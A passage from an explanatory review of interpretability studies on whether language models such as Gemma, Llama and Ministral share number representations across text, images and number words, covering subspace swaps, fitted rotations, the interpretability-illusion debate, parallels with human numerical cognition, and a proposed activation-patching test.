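A subspace learned on addition or subtraction worked well when reused directly for the other operation, as long as both used text or both used images. On average, it recovered 77.3% of the effect. This is much better evidence of sharing than the neuron overlaps between the two operations, because it shows that the model reads the result from many of the same directions after either calculation.

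Subspaces transferred less well between text and images. They recovered an average of 45.5% of the effect over all eight combinations, and 53.2% over the four in which the operation stayed the same, so the average for the four in which the operation changed too must be about 37.8%. Subspaces learned on images recovered 57.7% of the effect in text, but those learned on text recovered only 33.4% in images.

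Juan and colleagues correctly conclude that the conditions do not share identical directions, but the directions partly coincide. Half of the effect is substantial, because a random subspace scores zero by definition on the scale used to measure it. In text, the subspaces for addition and subtraction have an overlap of 0.45, where 1 means identical. Two random 22-dimensional subspaces of a 3,840-dimensional space would overlap by about 22/3,840, or 0.006.

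Text and images may differ because separate components write the result in each. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared the circuits that three models use for the same tasks in text and images, including sums such as "56 + 14". One of the models was Gemma 3 12B, an earlier relative of the model in the 2026 study. At the last token, the neurons and attention heads in the two circuits overlapped by 38% on average across tasks, on a scale where 0 is the overlap of random circuits.

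When the researchers replaced the text circuit's last-token components with those of the image circuit, or the reverse, performance hardly dropped, even though the two sets partly differ. The same swap failed completely at the positions that hold the problem itself. So text and images seem to need different components for reading the problem, while the components that produce the answer do a similar job in both.

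### Rotating and rescaling a change in the result

In aligned reuse, Juan and colleagues moved a change in the result from text into an image problem. Suppose the text problems are 17 + 14 and 17 + 35, with results 31 and 52. The difference between their activations, measured in the 22 coordinates of the text subspace, is the change from 31 to 52 as the model represents it in text. The researchers rotated and rescaled this change, then added it to the run on a picture of 17 + 14:

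h′ = h_b + R_image × αQ × Δz_text

Δz_text is the change in the text coordinates, Q is the rotation, α is a single number that sets the length, and R_image contains the directions of the image subspace. The intervention succeeds if the model outputs 52 when given an image of 17 + 14. The researchers fitted Q and α to one set of problems by least squares and tested them on others.

This raised the average recovery from 53.2% to 91.4%. These are the results for each direction, with the operation kept the same:

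| From and to | Direct reuse | Rotation only | Rotation and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, addition | 30.3% | 53.1% | 79.1% |
| Text to image, subtraction | 53.4% | 81.1% | 98.3% |
| Image to text, addition | 59.9% | 70.4% | 95.0% |
| Image to text, subtraction | 69.2% | 82.8% | 93.2% |
| Average | 53.2% | 71.8% | 91.4% |

An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch some directions more than others, reached 96.3%. A rotation with a single scale factor therefore does almost as well. Random rotations recovered less than 1%, with or without rescaling.

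Rescaling without rotation also failed, at 0.6%, but this is weak evidence that text and images use different directions. The order and orientation of the 22 directions within each matrix R are arbitrary, because the DAS edit depends only on the subspace that they span. If text and images used the same two directions but their matrices listed them in opposite order, rescaling alone would still fail because it would pair the wrong coordinates. The evidence that the directions differ comes from direct reuse, which doesn't depend on how each matrix lists them.

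Besides the fitted map, direct and aligned reuse differ in what they take from the other condition. Direct reuse tests the other condition's directions on activations from a single condition. Aligned reuse keeps the destination's own directions but imports a change from the other condition's activations, so it does transfer something from text into an image problem, or the reverse. Whether codes that need a fitted map should count as shared is a separate question.

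The fitted scales were about 0.65 from text to images and 1.28 from images to text. Juan and colleagues take the 0.65 to mean that the model's representation moves less for a given change in the result when the model reads the problem from an image. The true ratio of image movement to text movement is probably a little higher, because least squares shrinks both estimates when the match is imperfect. If each map reversed the other exactly, the scale from images to text would be 1/0.65, or 1.54, rather than 1.28. The true ratio should therefore lie between 0.65 and 1/1.28, or 0.78.

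The match also involves most of the subspace. The researchers needed the 16 to 19 best-matched pairs of directions, out of 22, to reach 95% of the full map's effect.

Addition and subtraction problems don't have the same operands, so to map between operations, the researchers matched changes in the result, such as 31 to 52, and averaged over all the problems that produce each change. Maps between operations within one modality, text or images, recovered 82.8%, while those that also changed the modality recovered 80.7%.

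Two maps, one changing the format and the other the operation, could also replace a map that changes both. To get from text addition to image subtraction, one can apply the map from text addition to image addition and then the map from image addition to image subtraction, or change the operation first. Both routes recovered 79.9% on average, almost as much as a map fitted directly. If each pair of conditions resembled each other only by accident, errors should build up when one map is applied after another.

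### Separating the next digit from the rest of the number

Gemma writes 52 digit by digit, so at the token where the researchers intervened, it is about to write the "5". Some or all of the shared geometry could therefore represent that digit rather than the full number.

To check, Juan and colleagues identified the directions that affect which digit the model picks. The model computes each digit's logit from that digit's output vector. Raising all ten logits equally doesn't change which is highest, so only the differences between the ten vectors matter. Subtracting the vectors' average from each one makes them sum to zero. Any one can then be calculated from the other nine, so together they span nine dimensions.

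Swaps depend heavily on these directions. Removing them from the causal subspaces reduced IIA to below 1% in every condition, while removing nine random directions instead left it between 34% and 79%.

They then split each 22-dimensional subspace into two parts. The *readout* part has 9 dimensions and contains everything in the subspace that directly affects the choice of the next digit. The *latent* part has the other 13, which are perpendicular to the directions that separate the digits, so a change in it can influence the output only if later layers transform it.

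The latent part still contains the number. The researchers set aside 20 of the 100 possible results and used the other 80 to fit a rotation and a scale between each pair of conditions. They then mapped the average latent activation for each of the 20 results from one condition into another and found the nearest of the 20 averages there. The nearest average belonged to the right number in 75.5% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing and 5.2% for maps fitted after shuffling the numbers.

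The 20 numbers were not used to fit the maps, but DAS had learned the subspaces from the whole range. Random 13-dimensional subspaces that are also perpendicular to the readout directions reached 38.3%. Information about the result is therefore widespread in the residual stream, and the latent part contains an especially clear version of it.

The latent part must contain some information about the tens as well as the last digit. Twenty numbers drawn at random from 0 to 99 have about nine different last digits, so someone who knew only the last digit and guessed among the numbers that share it would be right about 9 times in 20, or 45%. The 75.5% is well above that.

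### One frame for all four conditions

Twelve maps link the latent parts of the four conditions, one for each direction between each pair. Juan and colleagues asked whether all twelve could follow from a common frame, with one rotation and one scale linking each condition to it. The map from text addition to image subtraction, for example, would go from text addition to the frame and then from the frame to image subtraction.

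A common frame needs far fewer parameters. A rotation in 13 dimensions has one free angle for every pair of axes, and there are 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs. With the scale, that makes 79 parameters for each map. Twelve separate maps have

12 × 79 = 948

parameters. In the common frame, only the conditions' positions relative to one another matter, so one condition can serve as the reference. The other three need

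3 × 79 = 237

parameters, a quarter as many.

Two-thirds of this saving is unsurprising. If each map is the reverse of the map in the opposite direction, as with text to images and images to text, six maps are enough, and they have 474 parameters. The reduction from 474 to 237 is more interesting, because it works only if the maps are consistent when followed around a loop of conditions.

The common frame worked about as well as separate maps, finding the right unseen number in 74.8% of cases compared with 73.4%. When the researchers left out all information about one pair of conditions and reconstructed the link between them through the other conditions, retrieval was still correct in 71.1% of cases.

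Retrieval fell to 18.1% when addition and subtraction had to use the same rotation within each modality. Juan and colleagues take this as evidence that each condition has its own orientation, but the axes of each latent part are also arbitrary, so this test has the same weakness as rescaling without rotation.

The frame also preserves the order of the numbers. Using the full 22-dimensional subspaces, the researchers fitted a single rotation that takes the code for each number to the code for the next, such as from 31 to 32. They fitted it on text addition alone and tested it on held-out numbers. It led to the right neighbour in 65–70% of cases in all four conditions. But when they applied the rotation inside the model, the model wrote the next number in full in only 9.5% of cases, and accuracy fell with repeated steps. The model therefore probably doesn't add by taking such steps.

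### Writing 57 instead of 52

Swapping the latent part alone made the model write the donor's complete answer in only 3.2–6.4% of cases. Juan and colleagues suspected that the latent part affects the second digit and the readout part controls the first. They tested this by taking the two parts from different numbers.

Suppose the base is 17 + 14, with the answer 31. The researchers gave the model the readout part from a problem with the result 52 and the latent part from one with the result 57. Both numbers begin with 5, so the two parts agree about the digit that the model has to write now, and disagree only about the digit after it. The table shows averages over many such pairs, using 52 and 57 as the example:

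| Readout part from | Latent part from | Model writes 52 | Model writes 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 79.9% | – |
| 52 | 57 | 3.7% | 69.2% |
| 52 | an unrelated number | – | 8.9% |

The probability of the first digit was almost the same whether the two parts matched (96.3%) or not (96.5%). The change in the latent part therefore had no visible effect until the model reached the second digit.

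In a separate test, the researchers supplied the "5" and examined only the model's next prediction. With the latent part from 57, "7" became the most likely next digit in 77.6% of cases. Its average probability was 73.7%, compared with 1.0% when both parts came from 52. The researchers changed nothing further at this step, so the information must have come from the earlier, edited position through attention, which lets the model read what it stored at previous tokens. The effect of the edit appeared suddenly in the readout directions at layer 45, as expected if attention retrieves the information there.

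This is strong evidence that the model uses the latent part and has the second digit ready before it writes the first, and that the shared geometry therefore does more than prepare the next token.

It is less clear that the latent part represents a quantity, because it could instead hold the digits that the model will need later. When the readout part came from a number such as 52 and the latent part from a number such as 67, the model wrote 57 in 51.6% of cases, with one digit from each. This could happen if the latent part represents the whole number 67, since the model would need only its units digit at the second step, or if it mainly stores a 7 for later.

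A test without arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Juan and colleagues asked the model to repeat a number, as in "Repeat this number: 43 =", and compared its latent activations with those from arithmetic. After alignment, they could retrieve the right number in 65.1% of cases, slightly more than the 57.9% between two arithmetic conditions. However, the distances between numbers matched less closely between repetition and arithmetic than between arithmetic conditions. The latent part therefore at least partly encodes the number the model is about to write, however it got that number. The researchers cautiously call it a "latent numerical result state".

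Results with three-digit numbers would help to separate these explanations. An experimenter could change the latent part before the model writes the first digit, then check whether both remaining digits change to match. Two-digit numbers have only one digit left to check after the first.

### A second model

Juan and colleagues repeated much of the study with Mistral's Ministral 3 14B. They used layer 37 of 40 and a 32-dimensional subspace, which left 23 dimensions for the latent part. Swaps in the full subspace were much less effective than in Gemma, with an IIA between 29.9% and 40.1%.

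The latent geometry was nevertheless clearer. Maps between conditions gave the right unseen number in 93.4% of cases, and a common frame did equally well. However, random subspaces of the same size reached 72.3%, so comparing the result with the 5% expected from guessing overstates it.

Exchanging the latent part also redirected the second digit in a second model, though the effect accounted for a much smaller share of the answers than in the first. When both parts came from the same number, the model wrote that number in 28.6% of cases. When the latent part came from another number with the same first digit, the model wrote the other number in 31.3% of cases, and the probability of the first digit changed by less than one percentage point.

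The paper describes its Ministral experiments as a replication of the full chain of results, but it reports no reuse of a causal subspace between conditions in that model, either directly or after alignment. The finding that recovery rises from about half to over 90% after a rotation comes only from Gemma.

### Fourier directions in Gemma and Llama

The results of additions and subtractions form circles in Gemma's late layers, including one that orders them by their last digit, but these circles affect the answer less than in Llama. The researchers sorted the directions of each model's causal subspace by how close they are to the Fourier features of the result. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 closest directions alone produced about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the 11 closest produced 23% and the other 11 produced 7%, so most of the effect required both sets. Steering along Fourier directions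 made the intended number the most likely output in 52% of cases in Llama and about 5% in Gemma.

Text and images also have their circles in different planes. For addition, the planes' overlap averaged less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a maximum of 0.093. Text and images still share some directions in the full subspace, since its direct reuse recovers about half of the effect.

The contrast with Llama matters for the month and weekday experiments, which rely on Llama's circles. A model can apparently have well-organised Fourier features and still use mostly other directions to produce its answer.

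### Rotated digits within ordinary additions

Rotations also occur without images. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3 8B when the model only adds numerals, in problems such as "123+300" whose three-digit results it writes as one token.

The study first located the layer where the result reaches the last token. Replacing that token's activation with one from another problem never transferred the other problem's result up to layer 16, and always did from layer 17. Removing all attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of correct answers unchanged. Llama needs no further attention because it outputs the whole result at once, whereas Gemma needs more to produce its second digit. The division into a readout part and a latent part may therefore depend heavily on how Gemma splits numbers into tokens.

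The study then looked for directions that represent individual digits. To find the direction for a tens digit of 2, it took results between 400 and 499 and subtracted the average activation for all other tens digits from the average for 2. Moving the activation away from the direction for 2 and towards the direction for 5 should turn 423 into 453.

These directions depend on the other digits, so the best direction for changing the 2 into a 5 differs between 423 and 723. The study compared the directions for the same sum of units digits when the tens digits differed. Their average cosine similarity was 0.94 at layer 17 and 0.41 at layer 28. After a fitted rotation, the similarity was at least 0.99 in every layer from 17 to 28.

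Edits that used a direction learned with one hundreds digit mostly failed on numbers with another. After a rotation fitted for the new digit, the direction worked nearly as well as one learned with that digit. A random rotation, or one fitted for the wrong hundreds digit, did not help.

This test of rotation is easier than the one in Gemma. The map is fitted to the directions for all the digits in the new context, including the digit that the edit will insert. If the map fits well, the rotated direction is almost a copy of one learned in the new context, so it would be surprising if the edit failed. A stricter test would fit the rotation on some digits and use it to edit others, much as Juan and colleagues tested their maps on unseen numbers.

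Even so, the study affects how to interpret the 53.2% in Gemma. If the direction for a digit differs between 423 and 723, even when the format and operation are the same, then a difference in direction between text and images is weak evidence that the model treats them as separate kinds of number. Part of the difference in Llama may come from its output tokens. "423", "453", "723" and "753" are four different tokens, each with its own output vector, so the late layers have to do something different to replace "423" with "453" than to replace "723" with "753". This would also explain why the directions become less similar towards the end of the model.

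### Numerals in pictures and other limits

The text and image problems given to Gemma both use numerals. Models have much more trouble connecting 17 objects with a number symbol than reading "17 + 35" from a picture. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text and up to 49 black stones on a Go board. It counted both perfectly within these ranges, but its accuracy fell to zero for 50 or more stones, even though it already used the numbers from 50 to 99 to count characters.

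The model could still judge whether a picture and a text contained the same number of items, with over 70% accuracy for most numbers between 50 and 99. Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has separate codes for seen and written quantities and cannot turn an unfamiliar seen quantity into a numeral. Their model had only two layers for images and two for text, but they report a similar failure in a 32-billion-parameter model. We therefore can't assume that the shared geometry in Gemma covers quantities in general.

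The study of Gemma also includes no number words and no language other than English. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, give a hint of what number words might show. They put the numbers 1 to 9, as numerals and as English words, into sentences about tasks such as comparing, adding and naming the next number. In a two-dimensional plot of BERT's activations, numerals and number words occupied separate regions, but the numbers kept a similar order in both.

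Hu and colleagues measured differences between tasks more precisely than differences between formats. In a version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics, the subspaces for most pairs of tasks overlapped by less than 0.2, yet a linear map could relate most of them closely. This resembles the pattern in Gemma. But they did not intervene on the model, and a linear map is fairly easy to fit to only nine numbers, so their results don't show that a swap between "7" and "seven" would work, with or without a rotation.

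The Gemma experiments swap only results, so they don't show whether the 17 in a picture and the 17 in text enter the addition in the same form. By layer 43, the model could have converted two unrelated input codes into a common form for writing answers. This is plausible because Nikankin, Arad and colleagues found that the components that process the problem itself were not interchangeable between text and images.

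Juan and colleagues examined multiplication only in an appendix and only in text, with one operand below 10. In 47 × 6, for instance, the units give 7 × 6 = 42, which leaves 2 and carries 4. The tens give 4 × 6 + 4 = 28, so the answer is 282. Gemma seems to compute the product's approximate size before its exact value.

They found subspaces for the product and for intermediate values such as the 42 and the 28, but swaps affected the answer less than in addition and subtraction, and the important directions changed from layer to layer. At layer 43, the subspaces for multiplication resembled one another more than they resembled those for addition and subtraction. The researchers therefore left multiplication out of the main comparison, and they do not report trying an addition or subtraction subspace in a multiplication problem.

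## What a successful transfer shows about abstraction

Suppose an experimenter patches the activation for "seven" over the activation for "5" in "5 + 4 =" and the model writes 11. To conclude that the model has an abstract representation of seven, the experimenter still has to show that the patch carried the number itself, that the model normally uses the directions the patch changed, and that the model, not the experimenter, supplied any map between numerals and number words. The experimenter also has to decide whether a code that works in both formats counts as abstract.

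### Other explanations for a successful swap

The patch may have transferred an answer instead of an operand. This probably happened when neuron activations from a word problem restored the model's answer to the same sum in symbols, since both prompts had the same answer. Using a different value for the other operand in each prompt controls for this, because transferring the operand should then produce an answer that is correct for neither prompt. A source prompt without any calculation, such as "She lives at number seven", is an even stricter control because it has no answer to transfer.

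Two activations can also be interchangeable because both promote the same output token. This can't explain the swaps between months and sums, because their answers use different tokens. Juan and colleagues tested for this possibility by removing the directions that separate the digits' logits.

Similar embeddings could explain a successful transfer in the earliest layers. Patching the embedding of "seven" over "5" has the same effect as typing "seven + 4 =", so a correct answer shows only that the model can solve a problem in mixed formats. Longer number words make a good control. If a tokenizer splits "forty-seven" so that the last token is "seven", the embedding at that token represents 7, not 47. If the experimenter patches a middle-layer activation from that token over the "5" in "5 + 4 =", an output of 51 would mean that the model had combined the parts of the word, which the embedding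 alone can't explain, while an output of 11 would suggest that the patch had transferred only the last token's meaning.

Finally, the model may translate "seven" into its code for "7" before it calculates. The two formats would then share a numeral code rather than a neutral one. To test this, an experimenter can learn an operand's directions from numeral problems alone and try them on number words at every layer. If the model converts words to numerals, the directions should fail in early layers and work in later ones, while the directions for numerals stay roughly the same throughout. If it converts both formats into a neutral code, the directions for numerals should change too. The experimenter also has to switch off written reasoning, because the model could otherwise translate the words in its own text.

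### Whether a patch can create its own pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping a subspace can make a model behave as if a variable had changed even if the model doesn't normally use that subspace. They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

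The network uses only h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The value h₂ could affect the output, but it is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*.

With a base input of 3 and a donor input of 7, the hidden values are (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). Replacing the base's coordinate along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the donor's adds (2, 2, 0) to the base's hidden values, giving (5, 2, 3). The output is then 2 × 2 + 3 = 7, the same as for the donor input, although h₃ is still 3. The swap activates h₂, which is 0 for both inputs, because the inputs differ in h₁.

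Swapping activations along a single direction could produce false evidence of a shared number code. This could happen if one direction holds the value of a number word but no later layer uses it, while a second direction affects the neurons that add numerals but stays constant for number words. A swap along a mixture of the two would send the word's value into the addition. Patching the whole activation would not, because it would also copy the second direction's constant value.

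Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that mention two people. If Mary and John go to a store and John then hands someone a bottle of milk, the model should name Mary as the recipient. They used DAS to learn a single direction for the order of the two names, then swapped it between prompts with different orders. A successful swap makes the model prefer "John". In this table, a fall of 100% in the model's preference for the correct name means that, on average, it no longer prefers either name:

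| What they patched | Fall in preference for the correct name | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The disconnected part of the learned direction lies in the *null space* of the MLP's output weights, the directions those weights map to zero. It can't affect the output by itself, but removing it eliminates most of the learned direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP doesn't produce the effect either, so Makelov and colleagues conclude that the learned direction activates a dormant pathway.

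Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along null-space directions and that a sound explanation can include some of this variation. To show this, they apply the test to h₃, the value that the tiny network really uses. They split its direction, (0, 0, 1), into a null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 3 and a donor of 7, they calculate that the remainder alone gives an output of 3.8 instead of 7, so even h₃ would look like an illusion by this test.

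However, Wu and colleagues' calculation depends on the remainder having a length below one. An ordinary subspace swap uses directions of length one, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 7. They expect rescaling to make the discrepancy larger, but rescaling removes it. The rescaled test also gives 7 for the dubious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, because its remainder points the same way. The tiny network therefore doesn't show that the test rejects sound directions, but the test also can't identify the unsound direction in that network.

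Wu and colleagues object more strongly to the GPT-2 result. The direction in the MLP made the model give the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as finding nothing. The model's preference for the correct name can fall by half without changing its answer, for instance if the probability of that name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in preference because several components may contribute to one answer, so a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

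In their reply, Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall in which Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the donor's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend learning the direction from many examples and testing it on others. With numbers, testing a result swap on new examples guards against overfitting, but it still only shows whether the model writes the donor's result. An operand swap is a more informative test because the model still has to calculate.

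The main subspace swaps between months and sums, and between text and images, took place in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the problem less likely than inside an MLP. Information can bypass an MLP through the residual stream, so a patch inside the MLP can create a second route alongside the real one. At least three quarters of the dimensions in GPT-2's MLP activations are also disconnected from the output.

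Even in the residual stream, patching the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* explains how this can happen. The effect of patching a whole activation is approximately the sum of the effects of patching its perpendicular parts. If the whole patch raises a logit difference by 5 and a learned direction raises it by 8, the rest of the activation must lower it by about 3. Training that keeps rewarding larger effects favours such directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark of such methods, the median DAS score is two to three times that of a whole patch. Training DAS to match the network's own effect, instead of maximising the probability of the desired answer, removes most of the excess.

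A whole patch at the same layer and token is therefore a useful reference, because it involves no learning. The recovery scores for Gemma don't provide this comparison, since they divide the effect of one learned subspace by that of another. IIA can also hide an excess, because if a whole patch already produces the right answer, a stronger effect doesn't raise the score.

### Maps that can align almost anything

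Aligned reuse adds another difficulty because the experimenter supplies a map between the two formats. Suppose a model represents numerals and number words in unrelated ways. A lookup table could replace each number word's activation with that of the matching numeral, and every swap would succeed even though the link between "seven" and "7" is in the table and not in the model.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this point. If an experimenter may use any reversible map, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. With a sufficiently flexible map, the experimenter can then identify the input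 from its activation and choose a new activation that gives the desired answer.

They also trained such maps on Pythia language models, using a task like the one with Mary and John. IIA reached 100% with the most flexible maps, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. A map limited to rotations and reflections came close to 100% only when the 410-million-parameter model was fully trained, and its score roughly followed the model's progress. The flexible maps failed when the training and test prompts used different names.

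Rotations are far more restricted than unrestricted linear maps because they preserve angles and relative distances. Suppose the changes from 3 to 4 and from 3 to 5 are 20 degrees apart for numerals and 90 degrees apart for number words. No rotation can map both numeral changes onto the corresponding number-word changes, but an unrestricted linear map can. In 22 dimensions, an unrestricted linear map has 484 free parameters and can fit any 22 independent changes exactly, while a rotation with one scale factor has 232 free parameters.

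Testing on unseen numbers also rules out a lookup table. But the high recovery in Gemma after a rotation was measured on unseen *expressions*, such as new sums, whose results may have appeared during fitting. Juan and colleagues withheld some numbers entirely in a separate test, but that test matched average activations and did not involve changing the model's output. Even with 31 withheld, a map fitted on 30 and 32 may handle it by interpolating. A test that fits the map on results from 0 to 49 and then swaps results from 50 to 99 would be harder to pass this way.

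A rotation that passes such a test shows that the two codes have similar geometry, but the model may still have learned each code separately, from similar contexts.

### Translation, rotation and affine maps

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, investigated which kind of map best describes the effect of changing a prompt. They gave six models the same texts or images with different prompts, such as "Are there people?" and "How many people?", and fitted maps from the activations under one prompt to those under the other. These are the three most relevant kinds, with activations written as rows:

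| Map | Formula | Effect on the geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | Moves every activation by the same amount |
| Rotation and rescaling | c(x − a)Q + b | Also turns and resizes the whole arrangement |
| Affine | (x − a)M + b | Can also stretch and mix directions unevenly |

If the activations for number words differed from those for numerals only by a constant offset b, the change from "three" to "seven" would equal the change from "3" to "7", because b cancels. The two formats would then share directions, but replacing an activation from one format with an activation from the other could still fail. Suppose numerals have the coordinate n along some direction and number words have n + 10. "Seven" then has the coordinate 17, and copying it into a numeral problem gives 17 where the numeral would have 7. Subtracting each format's average before the swap solves this. Juan and colleagues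 avoided the problem by transferring the change between two results instead of a single activation.

In the prompt experiments, translation accounted for most of the explained change in activations, and the affine map added more than rotation did. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced activations with their mapped versions, more flexible maps generally brought the models' answers closer to those for the second prompt. The affine map was the least flexible map that nearly reproduced the second prompt's geometry, and a nonlinear map added little.

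The geometry plausibly changed because the model had to determine something different about each item. Rewriting "7" as "seven" doesn't change the quantity, so if a rotation failed to map numerals onto number words and an affine map was needed, that would be evidence against a common geometry. In Gemma, an unrestricted linear map between text and images did only slightly better than a rotation with rescaling.

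Cheng and Kriegeskorte also conclude that the parts of the change that translation misses have a disproportionate influence on behaviour. A map between number formats could likewise reproduce most of the activation but lose the difference between 7 and 8, so it should be judged by whether the model calculates correctly.

### Whether a rotated code is a shared code

Juan and colleagues describe rotated codes as an abstract concept of number in different coordinates. One defence is that the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. On this view, an activation represents seven because of how it relates to the activations for six, eight and the other numbers. Two models trained separately will have different axes even if they represent numbers in the same way, so it would be odd to require identical directions.

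But a trained model's weights are fixed, so a neuron that detects a seven along the direction used for numerals will miss a seven encoded along a perpendicular direction, however well the two arrangements match. To use both codes, the model needs either a component that converts one into the other or separate neurons for each.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the model itself contains the rotation. For arithmetic, the stricter requirement is more useful, because the model could have a separate set of addition neurons for each format even if the codes had the same shape. The difference matters for problems such as "seven + 4 =". A model that solves them has to combine the two operands somewhere, and the layer where the numeral directions start to work for "seven" would show where it does so.

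### The same dispute about the human brain

Psychologists have argued about a similar question for decades. *Linguistic experiential priors account for notation-dependent numerical representations* describes the *triple-code model*, which holds that people first represent digits and number words separately, then quickly convert both into a common code for magnitude. Researchers have looked for this code in many studies of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. According to *Spatial Arrangement and Set Size Influence the Coding of Non-symbolic Quantities*, if the code is abstract, the neurons that represent quantity there should be insensitive to format.

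Cohen Kadosh and Walsh (2009), in *Numerical representation in the parietal lobes*, challenged the claim that people represent numbers abstractly. According to *Arithmetic Memory Is Modality Specific*, they argued in part that most of the supporting evidence consists of failures to find a difference between formats. Such a failure may only mean that the measurement was too coarse. Likewise, if "7" and "seven" activate the same attention heads in a language model, a finer measurement might still find a difference in how the model represents them.

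Some experiments use the *distance effect*: people take longer to decide whether a number is larger than 5 when it is 6 than when it is 9. Libertus, Woldorff and Brannon (2007), in *Electrophysiological evidence for notation independence in numerical processing*, recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people compared numerals or groups of dots with 5. *Symbolic representations of infinity* describes another study, in which people compared number words more slowly than numerals but showed a similar distance effect for both. That result is consistent with a common code that takes longer to reach from words. But two separate codes with the same spacing between numbers would also produce similar distance effects, so the design has the same weakness as similarity measures that can't detect a rotation.

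Priming and adaptation experiments test the link between formats more directly. In priming, researchers show one number briefly and check whether people respond faster to the same or a nearby number in another format. *The case for a notation-independent representation of number* (2009), a commentary on Cohen Kadosh and Walsh, cites evidence that this happens even when people don't consciously see the first number. It suggests that notation may affect how quickly, precisely or automatically people reach a shared representation of magnitude. In adaptation, researchers repeat a quantity until the brain's response declines, then change only the format. If the response recovers, the neurons distinguish the formats.

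Researchers can also train a classifier to recognise numbers from brain activity in one format and test it on another, much as a probe trained on "7" can be tested on "seven". *Tactile to visual number priming in the left intraparietal cortex* cites evidence for a common code, but also two studies in which the coding differed between numerals and dot patterns. Numerals differ much more from dots than from number words, so a failure to transfer between numerals and dots doesn't rule out a shared code for numerals and number words.

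Pesenti and Andres (2009) called the usual definitions of abstract and non-abstract inaccurate. In *What is an (abstract) neural representation of quantity?* (2009), Piazza and Izard considered Cohen Kadosh and Walsh's definitions too shallow. *Abstract or not abstract?* (2009) proposed that abstractness is a matter of degree and that people may have separate automatic and intentional codes. Cohen Kadosh and Walsh replied to these commentaries in *Non-abstract numerical representations in the IPS* (2009), maintaining that people's default representations are not abstract.

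The studies of language models don't test whether a model uses a common code for number by default. A model might convert "seven" into such a code only when it has to calculate. An experimenter could test this by comparing the activation at "seven" in a sentence about a street address with the activation in a sum. An instruction at the start of each prompt would tell the model whether a calculation follows.

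### A test that would separate the explanations

Take "8 + 3 =" as the base and "nine minus seven equals" as the donor, and patch the activation at "seven" over the activation at "3". The second operand is the better choice here because its activation can also contain information about the operation and the first operand, so the output can reveal whether they moved with it. Every likely explanation predicts a different number:

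| Output | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 15 | The model added the donor's seven to its own 8 |
| 2 | The patch carried the donor's answer |
| 1 | The patch carried the seven and the subtraction: 8 − 7 |
| 5 | The patch carried only the subtraction: 8 − 3 |
| 16 | The patch carried both of the donor's operands: 9 + 7 |
| 7 | The model repeated the number without calculating |
| 11 | Nothing that affects the answer changed |

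An output of 15 from a whole patch would still leave open whether the formats share directions. The model might recognise the patched activation as a number word and process it separately, as it would in "8 + seven =". The experimenter should therefore learn the directions for the second operand from numeral problems alone, subtract each format's average, and swap only the coordinates along those directions. Repeating the swap after fitting a rotation on other numbers would test for matching geometry. The predictions are:

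| How the model represents "7" and "seven" | Numeral directions, unchanged | After a fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|
| The same code along the same directions | 15 | 15 |
| The same geometry along different directions | Not reliably 15 | 15 |
| Unrelated codes | Not reliably 15 | Not reliably 15 |
| An early conversion of words into the numeral code | 15 only after the conversion | 15 after the conversion, uncertain before it |

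To rule out similar embeddings as the explanation, the experimenter could use "ninety minus forty-seven equals" as the donor and patch at its last number token. An output of 55 would mean that the whole 47 had moved, while 15 would mean that only the "seven" had. The experimenter should also run the test in reverse, putting the "7" from "9 − 7 =" into "eight plus three equals". If the code is shared, the output should be "fifteen".

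The success rate between formats should be compared with the rate within one format, such as when the 7 from "9 − 7 =" replaces the 3 in "8 + 3 =". If that swap rarely produces 15, the chosen layer or token is unsuitable, and a failure with "seven" is little evidence about number words. The model is using one code for the operand in both formats if the numeral swap works and the same directions, unchanged, work almost as often for "seven". This conclusion also requires testing on numbers that weren't used to learn the directions, and finding an effect no larger than that of a whole patch.
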